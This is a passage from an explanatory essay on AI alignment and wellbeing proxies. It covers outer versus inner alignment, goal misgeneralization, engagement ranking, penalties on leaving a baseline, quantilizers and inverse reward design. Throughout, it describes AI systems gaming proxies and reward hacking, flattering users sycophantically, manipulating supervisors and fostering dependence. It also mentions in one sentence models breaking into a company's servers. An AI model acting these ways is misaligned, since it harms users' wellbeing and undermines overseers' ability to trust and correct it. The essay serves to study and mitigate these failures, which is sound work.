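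Researchers have built early versions of what such a system would need. A wellbeing function takes a description of a situation and returns a number for how good or bad it would be for people. In one project, people rated written scenarios for pleasantness, and a model learned to predict the ratings. *Happiness* gives these scores:

| Scenario | Score |
|---|---|
| You pull a lever so that a train hits one person instead of three | −4.6 |
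| You touch a coin to the exposed prongs of a plugged-in charger | −6 |
| You don't pull the lever, and the train is heading for three people | −7.9 |

Amazon's Alexa once suggested the coin trick to a ten-year-old girl who asked for a challenge. A system that checked its suggestions against this function would have had grounds to reject that one.

But the scores can't measure total happiness, because the function rates touching the coin as worse than a scenario in which a train hits someone. It may have learned how unpleasant each situation sounds, or how unpleasant it would be for the person in it. That could be good enough for a safety check, in which the system keeps its own goal and loses points for any action whose predicted wellbeing falls below a threshold. It would be a poor basis for deciding whom to save, though. *Happiness* mentions Paul Bloom's estimate that a seventy-year life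 contains about half a billion waking moments, if each lasts three seconds. A complete wellbeing function would have to predict how an action changes all of these moments for everyone it affects.

A perfect wellbeing function would make the problem of wireheading worse. Wireheading means stimulating the brain's pleasure centers with electrodes or drugs, and it might be the most direct way to raise happiness. If the function measured pleasure accurately and gave weight to nothing else, a powerful system would have a reason to wirehead everyone, even without any measurement error.

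In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick made the best-known argument that this would be bad for people. He imagined an experience machine that could give a person any experiences she liked. She could feel that she was writing a great novel or making friends while floating in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. Nozick expected that most people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to actually do things and be a certain kind of person, not just feel as if they were. If pleasure were all that mattered, they would have no reason to refuse.

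Hedonists reply that the refusal may have other causes. People may distrust the machine, worry about the family they would leave behind, or prefer the life they know. Someone who learned that she had always lived in such a machine might well want to stay. Hedonists can also point out that the refusal shows what people want, which may differ from what is best for them.

These replies are good enough to keep hedonism defensible as a theory, but they don't make it a safer objective. A hedonist who fully accepts them has to count wireheading humanity as a success if the pleasure lasted and nobody suffered along the way. She could still object to a system that neglected people's health or produced a short high, but not to a permanent high on the grounds that it was artificial.

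Sacco (2024) argues in *It's the biology, stupid! Proxy failures in economic decision making* that economists who treat pleasure as the goal of behavior have mistaken a proxy for the goal. The brain's reward signals evolved as rough guides to what helped organisms survive and stay healthy when resources were scarce. Modern companies can sell products that trigger these signals without providing the benefits, much as a click-maximizer finds headlines that draw clicks without interesting readers.

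This doesn't refute hedonism. Pleasure may have evolved because it helped our ancestors survive, but it doesn't follow that survival is what makes life good for us, any more than the evolutionary purpose of sex settles why people value it. Sacco's more useful point for hedonists is that dopamine mainly signals whether a reward was better than expected, not how pleasant it was. If what drives people back to something is partly separate from enjoyment, an AI system that learned from what people return to could give them strong cravings and little pleasure, which hedonists would count as harm.

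### A list of goods

An objective that included friendship, knowledge, achievement, health and happiness would give people some protection against both manipulated preferences and wireheading. If an AI system persuaded a lonely man that he doesn't want friends, he would still have none. Someone in the experience machine may feel that she is learning Portuguese and raising children, but she is doing neither. If the system measured these goods perfectly, it could raise the score for happiness by changing only what people feel, but it couldn't raise the scores for friendship, knowledge or achievement that way.

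Hendrycks reports the objection that a list of goods is elitist or paternalistic. Someone who cares nothing for art may have a good life, and it is condescending to tell him otherwise. This is more serious when an AI system acts on the list, because the system might keep steering him toward museums. But treating all preferences as equally good is also a problem. Hendrycks describes a person whose only preference, even after idealization, is to count the blades of grass on a lawn. On that view, a system that helped him count more grass would have done all it could for him.

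Defenders of the list can reply that its goods benefit only people who enjoy them. This removes most of the paternalism but makes enjoyment a condition of everything else on the list. They can also add autonomy to the list. *Happiness* suggests that imposing an experience on someone would then rarely improve their life, but also that the list may no longer contain a real variety of goods if autonomy and happiness determine whether the other goods count.

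Adding autonomy to the list also wouldn't stop a system that maximizes the total from overriding it. If forcing a teenager to study physics every evening raised his knowledge by 3 points and lowered his autonomy by 2, the system would force him. To protect him, the developers would have to make autonomy a limit that the system may not cross. They would then be maximizing the other goods within that limit rather than the whole list.

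Sen and Nussbaum prefer capabilities, which are real opportunities to do and be what one values. A system could then make sure that the teenager had a good physics teacher and let him decide whether to attend. This is the best answer to the charge of paternalism, but it is less useful for someone whose problem is how he uses his opportunities, such as a man who could see his friends on any evening but stays in with his phone.

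Someone also has to write the list and decide how much each good matters. Nussbaum has published a list of ten central capabilities, whereas Sen has declined to endorse a fixed list and would leave the choice to public discussion. An AI company with hundreds of millions of users in different cultures has no obvious authority to make these choices. Even if each listed good were measured perfectly, an omission could cause large harms because the system could deplete the missing good, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, and wrong weights could lead it to sacrifice one listed good for another.

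### One user and three verdicts

Irene has just moved to a new city and starts talking to a companion chatbot in the evenings. She enjoys it, but she also wants friends there. The company can choose between two versions of the chatbot. One keeps her company and encourages her to go out. The other gradually becomes the only company that she wants. The company uses hours of conversation as its proxy, but suppose that it could also measure everything else perfectly:

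| After a year | Encouraging version | All-absorbing version |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of conversation a day | 1 | 4 |
| Pleasure, from 0 to 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Satisfaction of the preferences she has by then | 60% | 95% |
| Satisfaction of the preferences she had at the start | 60% | 10% |
| Close friends in the city | 3 | 0 |

The all-absorbing version has the higher proxy score. Proxy gaming means raising the proxy without raising wellbeing, so whether this version has gamed the proxy depends on whether Irene's wellbeing is also higher.

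A hedonist would say that it is, since Irene has more pleasure with nothing subtracted from it, but might disagree after looking further ahead. Suppose Irene's pleasure stays at 8 for five years, then drops to 3 for the next fifteen because she has grown tired of the chatbot and has nobody else. Her average over the twenty years is 4.25, compared with 6 if the encouraging version had kept her at that level. The same behavior would then count as proxy gaming, and hours of conversation would have been a poor measure of her pleasure.

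Preference theorists would disagree about which of Irene's preferences count. The all-absorbing version has served her well by her current preferences, since she has almost everything she wants, but it has failed her badly by her original ones. Idealized preferences might resolve the disagreement if a fully informed Irene would reach the same verdict before and after the year, but she may not. She might be horrified at the start to learn that she would give up looking for friends, yet a year later know exactly what she had given up and not miss it.

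Most objective-goods theorists would consider the loss of three friendships a serious harm to Irene, however happy she is. A few might count the chatbot as a friend. Hendrycks suggests that an AI system that helped its user pursue shared virtues and grow might have a meaningful friendship with her, in Aristotle's sense. The encouraging version of the chatbot fits that description better, and with it Irene also keeps her three other friends.

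The table doesn't show how Irene's preferences changed. Its figures could be the same whether the chatbot learned to sound hurt whenever she had plans, or she tried a hiking club, found that she disliked groups and slowly realized that she was happier at home. Someone who values autonomy would object to the first history and accept the second. Hausman would also have more reason in the second case to treat her final preferences as evidence of what is good for her.

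A developer who trains a chatbot to maximize pleasure and one who trains it to maximize friendship would therefore disagree about whether the all-absorbing version had failed, even with identical data about Irene. They would agree about many other cases. Suppose a third version also keeps her talking for four hours a day, but she feels miserable, wishes she could stop and has no friends. She is worse off by every measure in the table except hours, so the company could reject this version without settling what wellbeing is. If it looked only at hours of conversation, it couldn't tell this version from the one she enjoys.

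## Is this a failure of outer alignment?

If a chatbot keeps a miserable user talking for four hours a day because its training rewarded prolonging conversations, AI researchers would call this a failure of outer alignment. If its training rewarded something better and it learned to prolong conversations anyway, they would call it a failure of inner alignment. The user can't tell which failure occurred, but the developer would have to fix different things in each case.

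### Two gaps and a test

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) defined outer and inner alignment for a trained system that itself searches for good actions, as a chess program does when it compares moves. They call the quantity that training maximizes the base objective, and the standard by which the system picks its actions the mesa-objective. Outer alignment means closing the gap between the programmers' intended goal and the base objective, while inner alignment means closing the one between the base objective and the mesa-objective.

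The inner gap can open because training selects a system only by what it does. For a system with internal settings $\theta$ that plans perfectly for its own goal, Hubinger and colleagues write

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi\, \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big].$$

Training selects the settings whose behavior $\pi_\theta$ scores best on the base objective. The system chooses the behavior that scores best on its own internal goal, so any goal that produces the same behavior during training does equally well on the base objective. An agent rewarded for reaching doors may learn to look for red things if every door in training is red.

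Some systems have no internal goal. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because someone designed it to, not because it searches for ways to do so, and a simple click predictor may also lack a goal. Many researchers therefore use "inner" more loosely, for any system that behaves as if its goal differed from its training objective.

Ngo (2022), in *Outer vs inner misalignment*, gives a test that uses only the system's behavior and the training objective. The trained system is put in a new situation without further training. If it behaves incompetently, its skills have failed to carry over, and the problem is neither outer nor inner. If it behaves competently but badly, the failure is outer if the behavior scores high on the original training objective and inner if it scores low.

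The app that competes with sleep scores close to the maximum when it leaves its user with almost no sleep, so this is a failure of outer alignment. That is the standard diagnosis whenever one welfare measure stands in for another, because a system that maximized the wrong measure perfectly would still go wrong. More data or a larger network would only bring the app closer to the bad result.

Hubinger later gave a similar definition of outer alignment in a comment that the AI researcher Alex Turner (2022) quotes in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two*. An objective is outer aligned if every model that is optimal for it, given perfect optimization and unlimited data, is aligned. Hardly any welfare measure would meet this definition, and many that fail it do no harm at the strength of optimization anyone applies to them. For example, Pan and colleagues' smaller traffic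 networks let the cars merge, even though their objective was just as flawed as that of the larger networks.

### When the objective was right

In goal misgeneralization, a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal, even though its training objective was correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports a clean example from the video game CoinRun. The agent starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. It earns 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward matches what the researchers wanted the agent to do.

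During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues moved it to random places, the agent usually ran past it to the end, avoiding enemies as competently as before. It had apparently learned to go right. It scored low on the training objective, so by Ngo's test this is a failure of inner alignment. The agent still responded to the coin to some extent, since it missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have.

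The rewards in the training levels were all correct, so changing them would not have been the obvious remedy. The researchers instead placed the coin randomly in some of the training levels, and doing so in just 2 percent greatly reduced the problem. A little variety helped less in another of their games, where the agent had to find cheese in a maze. The agent kept relying on the cheese's usual location until the cheese could appear anywhere in a fairly large region.

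The same could happen with a perfect measure of wellbeing. Suppose a developer trained a companion chatbot on such a measure, but only with people recovering alone from surgery, who felt better the longer they chatted. The chatbot might learn to keep people talking. If the developer then released it to students the night before an exam, it would keep them talking too, and its wellbeing score would fall. A chatbot rewarded for hours of conversation would treat the students the same way, but its score would rise. Ngo's test can distinguish these two cases, but reading a transcript would not.

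*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) extends the idea beyond reinforcement learning and adds that the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal. A chatbot that didn't know how to help the students would only lack a skill. The distinction matters because making a system more capable, the usual remedy for poor performance, can backfire. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers a system that plans by predicting each action's consequences and reward. If its reward predictions are biased, getting better at predicting consequences could make it better at pursuing the wrong goal.

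It is harder to establish what a system has learned to pursue. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) points out that researchers in these experiments see only behavior, so they can't confirm which goal the system has, or whether it has one. Langosco and colleagues ran further tests of whether their CoinRun agent was heading right or heading for the wall at the end of the level. The results favored heading right, but that conclusion is also drawn from behavior.

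### Why "proxy alignment" is an inner failure

In proxy gaming, the training objective stands in for the target. Hubinger and colleagues use the similar term "proxy alignment" for a different problem, in which the system's internal goal stands in for the training objective. The term is also confusing because a proxy-aligned system is misaligned and only looks aligned during training.

Their examples are cleaning robots. Suppose the training objective is a clean floor, which is also what the owner wants. One robot learns to maximize the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor, which keeps the floor clean until the robot discovers that it can scatter the dust and sweep it up again. Another learns to maximize the dust in its vacuum cleaner and eventually vacuums the soil out of a potted plant. Neither trick makes the floor cleaner, so neither scores well on the training objective.

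Training may favor such internal goals because they require less reasoning. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child who cares only about spreading her genes. To see why she should avoid stubbing her toe, she would have to work out that the injury slightly lowers her chance of having children twenty years later. A child who dislikes pain can decide much faster. An AI system in a complicated environment might likewise do better by following a rule of thumb than by working out how every action affects its score.

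*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that outer and inner failures can also occur together. Sometimes they partly cancel. Suppose a news feed was trained on clicks when few headlines were misleading, and learned to favor articles relevant to the reader. Once clickbait became common, the feed would miss many clicks, which is an inner failure. Retraining it on newer clicks would correct that failure but leave readers worse off.

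### Ratings and the model of the ratings

The objective of a chatbot trained on human feedback is the score from a reward model, not the ratings themselves. Hubinger and colleagues allow the base objective to be a trained model, so the reward model counts as the base objective here. Outer alignment can therefore fail in two ways, because ratings may differ from what is good for the user and the reward model may differ from the ratings.

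Suppose a chatbot starts repeating its conclusion six times. The reward model scores this highly because it has learned to reward length, but people who see the repetition dislike it. The chatbot also praises a hopeless business plan, and both the reward model and the plan's owner rate the praise highly. Both are outer failures by Ngo's test. People could remove the repetition by rating more answers of that kind, but more ratings from flattered users would only train the reward model to predict more accurately how much they like flattery.

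Someone who regards the ratings as the real objective could call the repetition an inner failure. The reward model learned from accurate records of what people preferred but picked up a correlate, length, just as the CoinRun agent picked up the direction of the coin. Hubinger and colleagues warn that training data can't determine how a learned model of the objective will score unfamiliar cases. Checking both gaps matters more here than the label. A developer can do this by showing the chatbot's highest-scoring answers to people and then finding out how those answers worked out for users.

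Ngo acknowledges that the test also becomes unclear in situations far from training, because there may be several reasonable ways to extend the objective to them. If raters judged only single replies, nobody can be sure how they would have rated a five-year friendship with a chatbot. They might have approved of every message but been appalled by the friendship as a whole. Ngo's alternative is to classify failures by their causes. A failure is outer if better training rewards could easily have prevented it, and inner if the system tends to generalize badly whatever the rewards. This gives a clearer answer when a few wrong ratings caused most of the harm, but many failures have both causes.

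Failures are also hard to classify when a system changes the person who judges it. Alice approves of the assistant that soothed her out of caring about her diet, but she would have disapproved before it changed her. If its objective was her future satisfaction, the failure is one of outer alignment. Ngo treats reward tampering as a separate category, but thinks that manipulating human supervisors is similar enough to other misbehavior that the ordinary categories usually suffice.

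### Whose aims count?

Hubinger and colleagues judge outer alignment by comparing the objective with what the programmers intend, while Ngo describes it as specifying a reward that captures human preferences. An objective can meet one definition and fail the other. If a company wants people to spend more time on its app, and its feed makes them do so, the objective matches the company's intention, but the users may still be worse off.

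Gabriel's list of things that an AI system could be aligned with makes it easier to say what has gone wrong. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, distinguishes instructions from expressed intentions, and his full list also includes revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. Say that a woman asks her feed for a friend's latest post, means to read it and go to bed, and stays for two hours:

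| Standard | What it requires | Does the feed meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Doing what she asked | Yes, if it showed her the post |
| Expressed intentions | Doing what she meant | No, because she meant to leave afterwards |
| Revealed preferences | Doing what her behavior suggests she prefers | Yes, if staying counts as preferring to stay |
| Informed preferences | Doing what she would want if suitably informed | Only if she would still have chosen the two hours |
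| Interests | Doing what is good for her | Depends on the account of wellbeing and on what she gave up |
| Values | Acting on sound moral principles | Depends partly on how the posts affect other people |

The company's instructions can also differ from its own intentions. Its managers may tell their engineers to maximize minutes because they want profits over the next ten years. If exhausted users eventually delete the app, the feed has followed the instruction without producing the profits the managers wanted, and the company has its own reason to change the objective.

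Gabriel favors values as the goal. In *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), Gabriel and Ghazavi argue that instructions, intentions and preferences can all be misinformed, irrational or unethical, and that researchers have tended to consider only a single operator. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) likewise asks whether developers should consider only the user or also other people's goals and wellbeing. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that Gabriel defines values too vaguely for anyone to put them into practice. The last row of the table would indeed give little help to an engineer who has to write an objective. The list is more useful for stopping a company from claiming that its feed is "aligned" without saying with what.

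If the target is users' wellbeing, the engagement feed is a failure of outer alignment whatever the company wanted. The company's intentions still determine who has to act. A company that wants its users to do well has a reason to adopt a better measure once someone shows it one, but if it wants only their time, users, competitors or the law would have to pressure it to change.

### The dispute over the division itself

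Turner thinks the division has misled researchers. He says it suggests a plan in which developers write an objective that captures what they want, then train a system to care only about that objective. He considers this plan unnecessary and extremely hard. A system that cares only about a grade has a reason to look for mistakes in the grading, so the developers would need a grading method with no exploitable mistakes. He says nobody has found one for any real task.

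In his view, reward is a tool that changes a network's internal workings, and it doesn't have to describe the goal, just as a chisel doesn't have to look like the statue it shapes. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it treats for lifting its front paws, without valuing lifted paws for their own sake.

He also argues from how people come to have values. The human brain has reward circuits, but a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends isn't maximizing their activity. To show what can happen when people control these circuits directly, Turner cites a woman who had an electrode implanted in her brain for chronic pain that also gave her erotic pleasure. She spent whole days stimulating herself and neglected her family and her hygiene. Turner concludes that human values are themselves a failure of inner alignment with these circuits, and that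 developers who insist on perfect inner alignment rule out the only way such values are known to have arisen.

If Turner is right, a system trained on an imperfect welfare measure won't necessarily fail. A chatbot rewarded whenever its user smiled might come to care about the user rather than about smiles. Turner claims only that nobody has shown that it wouldn't.

The best reply is that even if reward is a chisel, its quality still matters. In a dialogue that Turner wrote and Hubinger endorsed as a fair account of his own position, Hubinger grants that an imperfect reward is harmless if the system happens to learn the intended goal. But he adds that if developers want the system to seek gold coins, they will probably need further rewards to rule out silver ones. A reader of Turner's essay concluded that if rewards don't determine what a system will want, developers have even less control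 over it than they thought. Turner agrees that, other things being equal, it is better to reward good behavior than bad.

Each side has made some concessions. Hubinger has said that the original terminology's biggest mistake was to presume that the right way to build an aligned model is to find an aligned objective and a model that optimizes for it. He also wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models are "pretty well aligned", which fits Turner's view, since developers trained them on ratings known to be flawed. But he wrote this before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026. *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* suggests that anyone who keeps the terms should decide in advance what the reward has to specify and what the training process has to get right by itself.

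Turner's argument applies much better to chatbots than to recommender feeds. A chatbot's reward shapes it during training but plays no part when it later talks to a user, so what it learned to pursue is an open question. A recommender that ranks by predicted clicks maximizes that measure every time someone opens the app, because its developers programmed it to. Calling its failure one of outer alignment therefore doesn't require a theory of what goals it learned.

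### Three cases and where to intervene

| Case | Did the bad behavior score well in training? | Diagnosis | Where to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement-ranked feed | Yes, where angry replies counted as engagement | Outer, if the target is users' wellbeing; no failure by the standard of a company that wants only engagement | What the ranking counts, or the company's incentives |
| Sycophantic assistant | Yes, where raters liked the flattery | Mainly outer, perhaps with errors in the reward model | Who rates, when and on what; then the reward model |
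| Traffic controller | Yes, blocking the ramp raised average speed | Outer | The objective, by using travel time instead of speed |

The traffic controller is the easiest case to diagnose and repair, because Pan and colleagues already had a better measure. Adding more varied traffic, the remedy that worked in CoinRun, would not remove the reward for blocking the ramp.

The diagnosis for the feed is clear but depends on the target. The diagnosis for the assistant is the least certain of the three. Williams and colleagues designed their simulations so that the harmful replies earned good ratings. OpenAI hasn't published how its combined reward scored GPT-4o's flattery, so outsiders can't run the test on that model. If flattery scored high, OpenAI had to change its reward signals or their weights. If it scored low, the flattery came from how the model generalized, and OpenAI would have done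 better to keep the reward and train on more conversations in which users wanted unearned praise.

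## What narrows the gap between measure and wellbeing, and at what cost?

No signal measures wellbeing as well as travel time measures traffic, but social media companies have spent years looking for better signals than clicks. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports what the companies had learned by the time of the workshop that Milli and colleagues cite. Some of the evidence comes from insiders describing their own unpublished tests.

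### Asking people about single posts

Platforms can ask users whether a post was worth their time, or whether they want to see more like it. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already did this. Because users answer such questions about only a tiny share of posts, the platforms train a model to predict the missing answers and use its predictions to rank posts.

The predictions are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers. If predictions and answers are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.2 puts two random posts in the right order only about 56 percent of the time. Such predictions can still improve a feed, because the ranking picks a few posts from many. Out of 100 posts, the one with the highest prediction would on average get an answer half a standard deviation above the mean.

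The answers also depend on the wording. "Worth your time" is such a low bar that it hardly separates good posts from very good ones, and YouTube has used a scale that runs up to "absolutely outstanding". Companies can exploit this. According to former employees, Facebook chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its existing measures of misinformation. That may have been a sensible choice, but it made the survey poor independent evidence that users agreed with Facebook.

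Using survey answers in ranking can change what people see. When Facebook used predicted "worth your time" answers to rank political posts, views of misinformation fell by 12 percent in a 15-day test. Effects on wellbeing are much harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad measures such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare users who had its "meaningful social interactions" ranking with a group that had gone without it for six months, and found no difference in general wellbeing. So the change seems to have produced neither the benefit Zuckerberg hoped for nor a detectable harm to the average user.

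One platform advised that "a narrow scope works". For example, a platform can protect teenagers from unwanted messages from strangers, but raising general wellbeing is quite difficult. Ranking may also affect some people far more than average, such as someone with an eating disorder whose feed is full of diet videos.

A survey score is another proxy. Once it affects ranking, publishers have a reason to write posts that people feel they ought to call worthwhile, and a recommender could raise the score by changing users' tastes. Users answer seconds after reading, so their answers can't reflect how a year of such posts affects them. The Twitter study also showed that ranking a feed by stated preferences may turn it into an echo chamber.

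### What better ranking costs

Dropping engagement altogether is expensive for a platform. In experiments in 2020, mostly chronological feeds cut time spent by 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram over three months. Adding other signals to engagement costs far less and may eventually pay for itself:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time up after three months |
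| Facebook removed some quality signals, including one against clickbait, for a random group | Posts viewed up about 0.4% after one month | Activity down after two years |

Companies usually test a change for one or two weeks before launching it. A company that relied on such a test and looked only at use would probably have rejected YouTube's change and removed Facebook's clickbait filter. Those decisions, made to keep users' attention in the short run, would have reduced it over time.

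Participants also reported that some predictions of survey answers correlated with long-term use and others did not, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on this. Platforms can instead let users adjust their own feeds, but typically only a few percent do.

### Ranking by values

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked people about their values once rather than about each post. GPT-4o rated how strongly each post expressed each of the 19 basic values, from 0 to 6. Each value had a weight between −1 and 1, and a post's score was the weighted sum of its ratings. If a user gives tradition a weight of 1 and personal security a weight of 0.25, a post that expresses only security, rated 4, scores the same as one that expresses only tradition, rated 1.

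In the first experiment, 141 people saw two versions of their own X feed side by side. X's algorithm had ranked one, and the other put posts expressing one of the person's most important values at the top. They identified the value-ranked feed 76.1 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing. Their accuracy was 89.7 percent when the value was caring, but 47.1 percent when it was avoiding upsetting others.

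In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights with sliders, and they recognized their own feed 63.4 percent of the time. The rate was 72.6 percent for people who moved one slider and 61.5 percent for those who moved more. So users can notice value-based ranking, but many who set several values might not notice if a platform ignored their settings.

Neither experiment measured wellbeing, and each lasted one session. GPT-4o's ratings were slightly closer to the average human rating than a typical person's were, but nobody had written those posts to fool GPT-4o. If X ranked feeds this way, a publisher could add a caring sentence to an angry post to raise its rating. The method also only reordered posts that X's algorithm had already selected, so a user who wanted more posts about nature could get them only if the algorithm had selected some.

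### Penalties for leaving a trusted baseline

A company can also keep its flawed measure and limit how much the system changes its behavior to pursue it, for example through early stopping or the KL penalty used in chatbot training. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) shows what kind of penalty guarantees that people don't end up worse off than under a baseline policy, such as ordinary human driving.

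Suppose that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of $r$ in the situations that arise under the baseline. Let $\Delta_P$ and $\Delta_W$ be the changes in the proxy and the true reward when the system leaves the baseline, each in standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\Delta_W \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_P - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Here $\chi^2$, the chi-squared divergence, measures how much the mix of situations and actions differs from the baseline's. The square root is the most the proxy's errors could have contributed to the proxy's rise. Any rise beyond that must come from the true reward.

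With $r = 0.8$ and a proxy gain of 1, the true gain is at least 0.5 if $\chi^2$ is 1, and at least 0.125 if $\chi^2$ is 2.25. If $\chi^2$ is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the same proxy gain may come with a true loss. The formula applies only to situations that sometimes occur under the baseline. For example, if human drivers never did something, we can't use their driving to check whether the proxy scores it correctly.

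The proposed $\chi^2$ penalty grows much faster than the usual KL penalty for behavior that the baseline model almost never produces. Kwa and colleagues describe a chatbot that answers normally except once in a million times, when it gives a strange answer. If the baseline would have given that answer once in a trillion times, the increase adds about 0.00001 to the KL divergence but about 1 to $\chi^2$.

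The new penalty applies to the situations the system brings about as well as to its individual actions. In the insulin simulator, a policy can give slightly less insulin than the baseline at each step and still push the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Similarly, a companion chatbot whose replies are each only a little more possessive than normal could lead a user to stop seeing her friends over a year. Laidlaw and colleagues note that the distinction between actions and situations makes no difference when training treats each reply separately, but will matter once developers train chatbots on whole conversations.

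They tested the penalties in three of Pan and colleagues' environments and on a chatbot. In their version of the insulin task, the target is the patient's health and the proxy favors saving on insulin. Higher scores are better:

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
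| Usual KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| $\chi^2$ penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | Not run |

In the traffic and insulin tasks, training with the $\chi^2$ penalty achieved about 85 percent of the improvement over the baseline that training on the true reward achieved. In the pandemic task it achieved only 11 percent, presumably because the best policies were very different from the baseline.

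These results overstate how well all the penalties would work in practice, because the table reports each one at the strength that produced the highest true reward. A developer who can't observe wellbeing can't choose the strength that way. The formula suggests a value, but using it requires knowing $r$, and therefore some measurement of wellbeing under the baseline. The $\chi^2$ penalty did work well over a wider range of strengths. The guarantee is also only relative to the baseline. If that baseline is a company's current feed, staying close to it preserves whatever harm the feed already does.

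### Choosing at random from the better options

A quantilizer limits optimization by sampling from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as the replies a human adviser might give. It ranks these actions by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. Because a quantilizer chooses no action more than $1/q$ times as often as the original distribution would, its expected harm is at most $1/q$ times as high. Choosing from the top tenth can multiply expected harm by at most 10, and from the top hundredth by at most 100.

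Suppose an adviser is equally likely to give any of 1,000 replies. The benefit of a reply rises steadily with its proxy score, from 0 points for the lowest-scoring reply to 10 for the highest. But the top-scoring reply also does 200 points of harm, for example by persuading a patient to stop her medication.

| Choose from | Average benefit | Expected harm | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All replies | 5 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
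| Top half | 7.5 | 0.4 | 7.1 |
| Top fifth | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| Top tenth | 9.5 | 2 | 7.5 |
| Top hundredth | 9.95 | 20 | −10.05 |
| Highest score only | 10 | 200 | −190 |

Moderate selection does better than both the adviser and the maximizer. *Embedded Agency* compares it to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. But the best fraction depends on how much harm the worst reply does, which the developer wouldn't know. If that reply did 2,000 points of harm instead of 200, choosing from the top fifth would leave people at −1, slightly worse off than doing nothing.

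The risk of harm also accumulates with use. A system that chooses from the top tenth gives the harmful reply once in 100 conversations. Someone who asks it for advice every day for a year would have a 97 percent chance of receiving that reply at least once, compared with 31 percent from the ordinary adviser. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and depend heavily on the choice of distribution. If many ordinary replies are flattering and flattery scores well, the top tenth will be almost entirely flattery.

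Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee also requires a limit on how much good the proxy can overlook. When the proxy may overlook much good but only limited harm, either copying people or maximizing the proxy gives a better guarantee.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simple control tasks and games with deliberately bad proxies, such as rewarding a hopping robot for leaning forward. The quantilizers beat the maximizers in all three. But copying human players did somewhat better than quantilization in two of the three, including pinball, the only one with a theoretical guarantee. These results are more mixed than Carey's summary that quantilizers outperformed the baselines.

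*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects weaker optimization as a general safety measure because it restricts good plans as much as bad ones, which reduces performance too much. That objection is strongest for an agent that has to solve hard problems. A feed or a companion chatbot doesn't need the best possible output, and in the table, using the top fifth loses only a tenth of the benefit.

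The paper is more favorable to limiting how far ahead a system optimizes. It cites experiments in which agents learned from immediate results and an overseer's approval of each step, not from later outcomes. This prevented reward hacks that take several steps to set up. For wellbeing, the method's success would depend on whether the overseer could tell which steps were good for the user.

### Reading the objective as a clue

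All of these methods treat the proxy as something to maximize, within limits. In inverse reward design, the system treats it as evidence of what the designer wants. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from the assumption that designers choose an objective because it produces good behavior in the situations they have in mind. Let $\tilde w$ be the written objective, $w$ a guess at the true one, and $V_w(\tilde w)$ how good the resulting behavior would be according to $w$ in those situations. Then

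$$P(\tilde w \mid w) \propto e^{\beta V_w(\tilde w)},$$

where $\beta$ expresses how good the designer is at writing objectives. The system works backwards from this with Bayes' rule. It ends up uncertain between all the goals that would have produced the same behavior in the designer's tests.

Imagine that a developer tests a companion chatbot only in sessions of up to 20 minutes and gives it a point for every minute. Her tests fit the view that every minute helps the user. They fit equally well with the view that each minute after the twentieth costs the user half a point:

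| Session | If every minute helps | If later minutes harm | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 60 minutes | 60 | 0 | 30 | 0 |

A chatbot that maximized the average would still aim for an hour, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the system plan for the worst case instead. In this example, that means stopping at 20 minutes.

They tested inverse reward design on a simulated robot crossing a grid of dirt and grass. The designer had forgotten that lava might exist, but the test maps were 5 percent lava. A robot that took its objective literally often drove into the lava, while one that used inverse reward design mostly avoided it. Both did worse when they first sorted the terrain into categories they knew, because they could mistake lava for their destination.

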